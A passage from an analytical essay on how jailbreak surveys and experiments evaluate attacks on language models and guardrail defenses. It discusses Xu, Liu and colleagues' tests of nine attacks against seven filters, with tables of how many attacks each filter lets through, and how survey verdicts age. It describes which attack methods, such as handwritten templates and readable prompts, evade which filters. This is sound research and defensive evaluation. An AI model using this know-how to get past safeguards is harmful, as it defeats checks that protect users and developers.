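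How much a false alarm matters depends on what the guardrail does with the flagged prompt. If it only sends the prompt to a slower, more accurate filter, as in Anthropic's newer system, 20,000 false alarms in a million prompts may be acceptable. If it refuses the prompt, many users will notice.

### Nine attacks and seven defenses

Readers can also weigh security against false alarms using the results of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*. (These are not the Xu and colleagues who published an SoK in 2026.) Their paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, not at a security conference. It is mostly an experiment, though they call it a survey. They ran nine attacks on up to three models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo), using 60 harmful questions, and then tested seven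 defenses.

Handwritten templates did best overall. On GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, a collection of templates from an earlier study succeeded on all 60 questions, as did the methods from *Jailbroken* and GPTFuzz, which mutates existing jailbreaks. Llama 2 was harder to attack. The *Jailbroken* methods again succeeded on every question, but GPTFuzz succeeded on only 43%, GCG on 28% and AutoDAN on 13%. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks are less effective than attacks that need no access to the model's internals.

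That conclusion depends partly on how many tries each attack had. The template collection had 385 tries per question, while DeepInception had five. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 10% of the questions and TAP on 83%, but their success rates per try were much closer, at 10.0% and 12.8%. AutoDAN, a white-box attack, succeeded on 20% of its tries on Vicuna, close to the 23% for the *Jailbroken* methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues report success rates both per question and per try.

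The judge's error rate is another reason for caution. Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small classifier on 1,068 hand-labeled responses, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 87.4% for GPT-4. They used it on nearly 200,000 responses and then checked another random sample by hand. On Llama 2, the judge labeled 3.3% of the template attempts as successes. With an 8% error rate, many of those could be mistakes if the judge tends to label failed attempts as successes.

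Formatting also changed the results. When Xu, Liu and colleagues left out one of the markers that Llama 2's prompt format places around a user's message, the templates' success rate per try rose from 3.3% to 13.9%. A detail like this, which a survey would be unlikely to mention, could easily lead two papers to report different results for the same attack.

They tested each defense on the prompts that had worked on the undefended model and measured how many it let through. They also ran 805 harmless prompts through each defense. The table gives their results for Vicuna. "Attacks let through" is the average over the nine attacks. The last two columns apply their rates to a million prompts, again assuming that one in 1,000 is an attack.

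| Defense | Attacks let through | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught per million | Harmless prompts blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (open-source filter) | 0.6% | 99.3% | 994 | 992,000 |
| Bergeron (a second language model checks the first) | 29.1% | 1.9% | 709 | 18,600 |
| RA-LLM (removes random words) | 40.6% | 24.5% | 594 | 244,000 |
| Perplexity filter | 41.5% | 24.5% | 585 | 244,000 |
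| LLM Guard (open-source filter) | 63.5% | 0.9% | 365 | 8,700 |
| SmoothLLM (changes random characters) | 65.2% | 10.9% | 348 | 109,000 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 89.9% | 0.2% | 101 | 2,500 |

The columns per million are only illustrative, since real attackers don't use these nine methods in equal numbers. They do show how misleading a detection rate is by itself. Aegis caught nearly every attack because it blocked nearly everything. (RA-LLM and the perplexity filter blocked exactly the same number of harmless prompts on Vicuna but quite different numbers on Llama 2, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

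Xu, Liu and colleagues consider Bergeron the most effective of the seven defenses and the others inadequate. Bergeron balances security and utility best, but it costs more to run because it needs extra calls to a language model. They found SmoothLLM and RA-LLM slow because both check each prompt repeatedly. A company with little money and few attackers might reasonably choose LLM Guard, even though it misses most attacks.

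Even Bergeron's results are less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. On GPT-3.5, it stopped 94% of the 5,000 template prompts that had worked, but the 314 that got through average about five for each of the 60 questions. On Vicuna, 4,213 got through, or about 70 per question. These prompts may be concentrated on certain questions, so not every question necessarily remained open to attack.

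The averages for Llama 2 are too low. DeepInception never worked on that model, so there were no successful prompts with which to test the defenses. Xu, Liu and colleagues recorded this as a pass rate of 0% and included it in the average, as if every defense had stopped the attack. Without that entry, Bergeron's average rises from 10.8% to 12.2%, and the moderation filter's from 81.7% to 92.0%. The order of the defenses hardly changes, but comparing the averages across models would be misleading about how much safer Llama 2 was.

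### What each kind of review lets a reader conclude

Perplexity filters illustrate the difference between summarizing a defense and testing it. Yi and colleagues explained what the filters are for and what might go wrong, and called them promising, but ran no experiments. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a filter on Llama 2 and got results that few developers would call promising. It stopped all of the GCG prompts that had worked, but it let through 94% of those from PAIR, which writes readable prompts, and blocked 31% of harmless prompts.

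SmoothLLM's results also depend heavily on the attack. On Vicuna, it let through 15% of GCG prompts but 97% of AutoDAN prompts, which are readable and still work after a few characters are changed. Its average of 65% doesn't show this difference. A reader could have predicted which attack would do better from a summary of how SmoothLLM works, but not by how much.

Without experiments, a survey author can still compare methods by their requirements, such as whether a defense needs the model's weights, and show where evidence is missing. But the author can't rank methods whose developers tested them on different models with different judges.

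An experimental comparison has a different gap, because its results cover only what was tested. Xu, Liu and colleagues excluded two defenses, erase-and-check because it didn't scale and RAIN because it was too slow. They also left out GPT-4 because of the expense, after testing GPT-3.5 took more than 79,000 queries. Their taxonomy has a category for attacks that exploit gaps in safety training, such as translation into rare languages, but they didn't test any of those attacks. The defense they ranked best of seven is therefore the best only among defenses that were popular, had public code and ran in a reasonable time.

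Wang and colleagues offer a better method for choosing a guardrail than either the survey by Yi and colleagues or the comparison by Xu, Liu and colleagues. A developer can use the six questions to discard unsuitable guardrails and the three kinds of measurement to compare the rest. The method remains useful for guardrails built after the paper appeared. Developers still have to decide how much delay and how many false refusals their own product can tolerate, so a single overall ranking would depend on weights that another company might not share.

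### Whether systematization papers are better

SoK papers at security conferences have passed a stricter test than surveys simply posted online. The committee can reject a mere catalogue, and the published concerns give readers some warning of a paper's weaknesses. But the best experiments on jailbreaks don't all come from SoK papers. Chu and colleagues' JailbreakRadar, which covers 17 attacks and eight defenses, isn't labeled an SoK. Xin and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research center, overlook earlier work when they claim in their summary that previous evaluations tested only the models and ignored the filters around them. Xu, Liu and colleagues had tested LLM Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter two years earlier, and Wang and colleagues had also tested guardrails.

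Security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows the defense, which should give them an advantage in adaptive testing. But some researchers also use "adaptive" for attacks such as TAP, which revise a prompt after reading the target's answers but aren't designed for a particular defense. Wang and colleagues call some of their attacks adaptive, but they compared guardrails on a common set of published attacks. This makes the comparison fair but the attacker weaker than a real one could be. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing guardrails under known attacks than for predicting how any of them would do against a determined attacker.

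The defense test by Xu, Liu and colleagues was static in a stricter sense because they created the prompts without any defense in place and never revised them. The attacker didn't know that a defense existed. Pass rates against an informed attacker are probably higher, perhaps much higher, as in the later tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Systematization papers at security venues can also have weak judges. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems lacked criteria specific to each harmful request, which led to misleading conclusions about how well attacks worked. Four of its five authors had also worked on the guardrail SoK, whose judge scored how harmful and detailed each response was. That general standard may not establish whether the response contained what the attacker needed.

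Experimental results can also become outdated faster than explanations. Xu, Liu and colleagues finished their tests before AutoDAN's developers made significant changes to its code in February 2024, and they warn that this may affect their results. Their figures for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's filter describe particular versions from around that time. The explanation of why perplexity filters miss readable attacks has lasted longer, and Luo and Han's results from 2026 agree with it. Literature-only surveys have the same problem with figures, because they copy them from even older experiments. Xu, Liu and colleagues did, however, release their data and test framework, so others could repeat the comparison on newer models.

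Broad surveys are more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which threat matters. A developer who reads only Wang and colleagues will learn a lot about filters but little about how fine-tuning removes refusals or how poisoned data can plant a backdoor. Chen and colleagues cover images, and Shayegani and colleagues cover applications that combine several models and tools. Security researchers have begun to fill some of these gaps with further specialized papers, including *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (August 2026) and *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (September 2026). A developer of an email assistant might need both as well as the guardrail paper, and would still have to work out whether a filter that did well on single messages would stop an attack spread over a long conversation.

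## Why surveys go out of date within months

A survey describes the attacks, models and defenses that its authors knew about when they stopped reading, and all three change quickly. By a 2026 count from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median leading model held its lead for about seven weeks. Parts of an old survey can still be accurate after a new model takes the lead, so its remaining usefulness depends on which parts are out of date.

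### Four kinds of ageing

A survey is most noticeably out of date when new classes of attack appear. Peng and colleagues first posted their survey in October 2024. Four months later, three groups posted papers on kinds of attack it didn't cover. One attack interferes with the step-by-step reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Another uses extra computing power to work out which prompt to try next, and the third trains small models to find jailbreaks by themselves. A survey that lacks these attacks can still be right about older ones, but its readers can't tell what is missing.

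Models also change after researchers test them. OpenAI's February 2024 update to GPT-3.5, for example, put Chu and colleagues' earlier success rates for handwritten jailbreaks out of date, even though the model kept its name. Open-weight models don't have this problem, since anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. But people gradually stop using them, and a correct figure for Llama 2 is little help to someone choosing a model today.

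Outdated verdicts on defenses are especially harmful because a reader who trusts one may install something that doesn't work. RPO, a defensive suffix that two surveys reported favorably in 2024, failed adaptive tests in October 2025, fifteen months after Yi and colleagues posted their survey.

A survey's categories can also become outdated. In 2024 Peng and colleagues put PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts for another, under "adversarial prompting" with optimized suffixes, and put gradual escalation under "other" techniques. By 2026 they were reporting on reasoning models that could plan and carry out a whole escalating conversation. That attack fit both categories, but neither described what was new about it.

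A survey with many entries goes out of date sooner than most of its entries do. Suppose a survey recommends 30 defenses, and each has a 1% chance every month, independently of the others, that someone breaks it. The chance that all 30 recommendations still hold after a year is

$$0.99^{30 \times 12} \approx 2.7\%$$

On average, though, about 27 of the 30 would still hold. A reader who knows only that the survey is a year old can't tell which ones don't.

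### What nineteen months of revision changed

Peng and colleagues kept revising their survey, and the fourth version is dated May 27, 2026. The table compares it with the first.

| | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Prompt-based, model-based, multimodal, multilingual | Six families, including new ones for agents and for attacks on reasoning |
| Research gaps | Alignment, defenses, benchmarks, ethics | The same, plus reasoning models, autonomous agents and hidden biases in judges |
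| Defenses the conclusion recommends combining | RPO, semantic smoothing, unlearning, alignment checking, AutoDefense | The same five, plus LLM Salting and SafeBehavior |
| "Emerging threats" | Word-substitution ciphers | The same ciphers, plus attacks that combine reasoning, agents and several types of input |
| The authors' own test | GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, October 2024 | The same test |

The additions are useful, since the first version didn't cover attacks on reasoning, but there are few of them. Of the 94 references in the fourth version, 12 are dated 2025 or 2026, and two of those are older papers that were later published at conferences. These are FigStep, which puts harmful text in a picture and first appeared in November 2023, and the comparison of attacks by Chu and colleagues, which first appeared in February 2024. The newest work therefore makes up about a tenth of the references.

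The old passages were revised more lightly. In the paragraph on new alignment techniques, "shall" became "should" and names replaced numbered citations, but the claims stayed the same. Both the first and fourth versions mistakenly cite the SafeDecoding paper as the source for semantic smoothing. SafeDecoding changes the probabilities of the model's next words, while semantic smoothing transforms the prompt. In May 2026, the survey still described word-substitution ciphers, which come from a February 2024 paper, as an emerging threat.

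The new sections use the term "alignment regression" for two different things. In one section, it means that stronger reasoning models get better at undoing the safety training of other models. In the next, it means that a model loses some of its safety training when someone fine-tunes it for another task.

The survey's own test has aged better because its caption gives the date, October 15, 2024. In that test, GPT-4o and a version of the search assistant Perplexity Pro that ran on it revealed the hidden instructions from their developers, which is prompt leaking rather than a jailbreak. A reader in 2026 can see that the result describes the two products as they were in October 2024. Most of the survey's verdicts on defenses have no date except the year in the citation, which shows when the claim was first made, not when it was last checked.

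Survey authors add new attacks more readily than they recheck old defenses, probably because adding attacks is less work. They can cover a new family of attacks by reading a few papers and writing a few paragraphs, but to recheck the defenses they would have to search for later tests of each one, and many of those searches would find nothing to add.

### A claim that was doubtful from the start

In a July 2024 survey, Yi and colleagues cited AutoDAN's best success rate of 35% as evidence that gradient attacks had not proven effective on models with good safety training, such as Llama-2-chat. (This AutoDAN uses gradients to build a readable suffix one token at a time, unlike the genetic algorithm of the same name.) The method came out in 2023, at least six months before the survey.

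Other passages in the survey are hard to reconcile with the claim. One subsection later, Yi and colleagues list Llama 2 among the models that an attack called COLD had worked on. COLD searches for prompts with Langevin dynamics, a method that follows gradients while adding random noise. But they classify COLD as logits-based, so it doesn't count against their conclusion about gradients. They also group LAA with the gradient attacks, and it did far better on Llama 2 than AutoDAN.

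The table gives results from several groups for Llama 2 chat models.

| Attack | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (gradient version) | Figure given by Yi and colleagues | 35% |
| GCG | Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | Qi and colleagues, 2024 | 36.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | Qi and colleagues, 2024 | 65.6% |
| LAA | Chu and colleagues, 2024 | 88% |
| Gradient attack on embeddings | Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 | Began to comply with 100% |

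These groups used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. The 28% for GCG partly supports Yi and colleagues. LAA is evidence against them only under their own grouping, since it doesn't use gradients. The attack on embeddings needs the model's weights. Still, GCG is the best-known gradient attack, and in one test it succeeded on nearly two thirds of the requests.

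The mistake was to generalize from one method to a whole class of attacks, and from one model to every model with good safety training. A narrower sentence, such as "the best reported success rate for AutoDAN on Llama-2-chat is 35%", would have needed no correction. The claim was already too broad when the survey appeared, so more frequent updates wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

### How fast medical reviews age

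Medical researchers have measured how soon their own reviews need updating. A systematic review in medicine uses a repeatable search to collect the trials of a treatment, and often pools their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues studied 100 such reviews of specific drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005. For each one, they looked for a "signal", meaning later evidence important enough to justify an update.

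New trials counted as a numerical signal if, for deaths or one of the review's main outcomes, they changed whether a result was statistically significant or changed the size of an effect by at least half. Signals based on judgment included new information about harm and caveats that would change what doctors decide.

Half of the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% before publication.

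These figures aren't directly comparable with jailbreak surveys, because the medical reviews each dealt with one kind of treatment and included a median of only 13 studies, while a jailbreak survey covers dozens of attacks and defenses. A comparison would first require defining a signal for jailbreaks, which might be an independent test that changes a defense's measured success by half, or a new class of attack that the survey's recommended defenses don't address. By that standard, the first version of the survey by Peng and colleagues probably had a signal within four months. But this is only one survey, chosen because its history is easy to follow, so it can't establish an average.

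Some of Shojania and colleagues' findings probably do apply to jailbreak surveys. At any given time, reviews on heart and circulatory disease were 2.7 times as likely as other reviews to get a signal that they needed updating. Reviews of trials with inconsistent results were about 2.2 times as likely to get one as reviews of trials that agreed. Jailbreak results are also inconsistent, as the range for GCG on Llama 2 shows.

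Their figures also suggest that much of the ageing happened before publication. Only 4% of the reviews had a signal within a year of the end of the literature search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. The same team found that reviews in journals were published a median of 1.3 years after the search.

### From the last search to print

Jailbreak surveys can appear as preprints much sooner than that. The first version by Peng and colleagues cites preprints from September 2024, a month before it appeared. The gap is longer for the fourth version. Its latest cited preprint with a listed month is from December 2025, about five months before the revision, though it also cites a few papers published in 2026.

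Formal publication then takes much longer. Wang and colleagues posted their review of guardrails in June 2025 and presented it at a symposium eleven months later, in May 2026. The comparison of attacks by Chu and colleagues took seventeen months to get from a preprint in February 2024 to a conference in July 2025. They updated it during that time, since their tests include Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024.

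The delays before and after the preprint add up to between 12 months (1 + 11) and 22 months (5 + 17). This range is rough because the two delays come from different papers. If the leading model changed every seven weeks, it would change between 7 and 14 times in that period. Preprints used to spare readers most of this wait, but since late 2025 surveys have been harder to post as preprints.

### Too many surveys, and arXiv's rule

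Jin et al. and Yi et al. both posted surveys in July 2024, and both promised a comprehensive account. A later survey of work from 2022 to 2025, *Jailbreaking LLMs*, claims to be "the first unified rigorous systematization" of the threats to language models. These claims are hard to reconcile, but researchers have good reasons to write a new survey instead of correcting an old one. A survey needs no experiments, and others may cite it for years. Correcting another group's survey earns no comparable credit. Medical organizations also told Shojania's team that a lack of academic credit was one of the barriers to updating reviews.

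Language models have made surveys even easier to write. On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it requires peer review for computer-science surveys. The rule also covers position papers, which argue for a point of view.

arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media, and that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. The Decoder reports that such papers had once been rare and of high quality. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and it doesn't have the resources to check the quality of each paper in depth, so it decided to rely on outside reviewers. It also described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule, because reviews had never been an official type of submission and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. Other sections may follow if they face a similar flood.

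The rule still allows surveys. Early coverage made it sound broader than it is, and 404 Media later corrected its story. The rule's main drawback is that it delays good surveys along with bad ones. If a journal takes eight months to accept a survey, the authors must either update it during that time or post one that is eight months out of date. Before the rule, they could post it immediately and let readers judge its quality.

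Peer review may also fail to filter out poor work. The same 404 Media article mentions a journal that had to retract a paper containing an absurd AI-generated picture, and reviewers who had used ChatGPT to cut corners. Reviewers may catch a survey that lacks substance, but they are less likely to check whether each of its 30 verdicts on defenses still holds. A survey can therefore pass even if it repeats a claim that someone disproved during the review.

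Authors can get around the delay by posting elsewhere. According to the Stanford Digital Repository, Stanford authors can post a preprint there and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing it. If many universities offer the same option, preprints of surveys will be scattered across servers that jailbreak researchers rarely search.

arXiv's peer-review requirement for surveys is probably a reasonable trade-off for readers. It should keep out many surveys that add nothing. The delay matters less because arXiv still posts ordinary research papers without peer review, and those are a better source for last month's attacks anyway. Newcomers lose more, because they depend on surveys to learn which new papers matter.

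The rule may also encourage authors to do more than summarize. A paper with its own experiments is easier to justify as ordinary research, so a group that tests the attacks it reviews may be able to post its results sooner, if moderators treat such papers that way.

### Revisions, databases, leaderboards and dates

Revising a survey lets people who already know it find the new version in the same place, but a citation often doesn't show which version the citing author read. A paper from early 2025 that cites Peng and colleagues can't have relied on their section about attacks on reasoning, although a reader who follows the citation in 2026 will find that section. A list of changes would help, especially if it separated rechecked entries from those that were only reworded.

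Databases of attacks can keep up with new classes of attack better than surveys can, because a record can be added without redesigning a taxonomy. Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language-model applications, keeps a database of published attacks. Its record *Multimodal LLM Jailbreak* describes JMLLM, the attack from Mao and colleagues' group that combines text, pictures and speech, reports that it worked to varying degrees on 13 models, and links to the paper.

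A record like this is much less useful for judging whether an attack still works. Promptfoo bases its description on the original paper, so unless someone repeats the attack on newer models, the description goes out of date just as a survey entry does. The maintainer may also lose interest or prioritize attacks that the company's product can test for.

Leaderboards such as RobustBench, which covers image classifiers, keep verdicts current better than surveys do, but their tests also go out of date. JailbreakBench, for example, is also an evolving collection of jailbreak prompts, as Peng and colleagues note. If maintainers add new prompts to a test, they have to rerun the old entries before anyone can compare the scores. They can do that with open-weight models, but not with commercial models that their providers have withdrawn. If they leave the prompts unchanged, developers will train against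 them, and the scores will improve faster than security does.

The easiest remedy is to date each verdict. Readers can't tell how old a verdict like "Effective against jailbreaks" is. "As of July 2024, only the developers had tested this, on two models, against attacks that weren't adapted to it" is a line longer, but it remains true after someone breaks the defense. The survey will still go out of date, but the dates keep readers from mistaking an old result for a recent one.

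Authors can also look for new evidence without repeating the whole review. Shojania's team tried several ways of searching for new trials. The best combination was a search for articles related to the three newest and three largest trials in each review, plus a search by subject. It found most of the important new evidence, and researchers had to screen a median of only 71 records per review.

A jailbreak survey's authors could use a similar shortcut: every few months, they could search for papers that cite the defenses they recommend most strongly, and read those that report a new test. This search would very likely have turned up the adaptive tests of RPO in October 2025, before Peng and colleagues recommended RPO again in May 2026. It makes sense to start with the recommended defenses because mistakes about them do the most harm. The authors could leave the rest of the survey unchanged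 as long as each entry had a date.

### What ages slowly

A survey's definitions and threat models stay useful longest. Biggio and Roli's way of describing attackers dates from 2017, before modern chatbots, but it still describes someone attacking an email assistant. Advice on measurement also lasts, since a judge that only checks for refusals will overstate attack success on next year's models too.

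Explanations also tend to outlast results, as with perplexity filters. Both versions of the survey by Peng and colleagues present two accounts from 2023. One describes two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and the other is a theorem by Wolf and colleagues. Neither needed rewriting when reasoning models arrived, although researchers still have to find out how much each explains about the newer models.

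Evidence that a defense fails also stays valid longer than a claim that it works. The claim holds only until someone finds a better attack, while an attack that breaks a defense on an open-weight model can be repeated years later. But the provider of a commercial service can fix the weakness, so a survey should date failures there as carefully as successes.

Success rates on commercial models go out of date fastest, but they can stay useful if the researchers recorded the exact requests, judge and number of tries. Someone can then run the same test on a newer model and measure how much the rate has changed.
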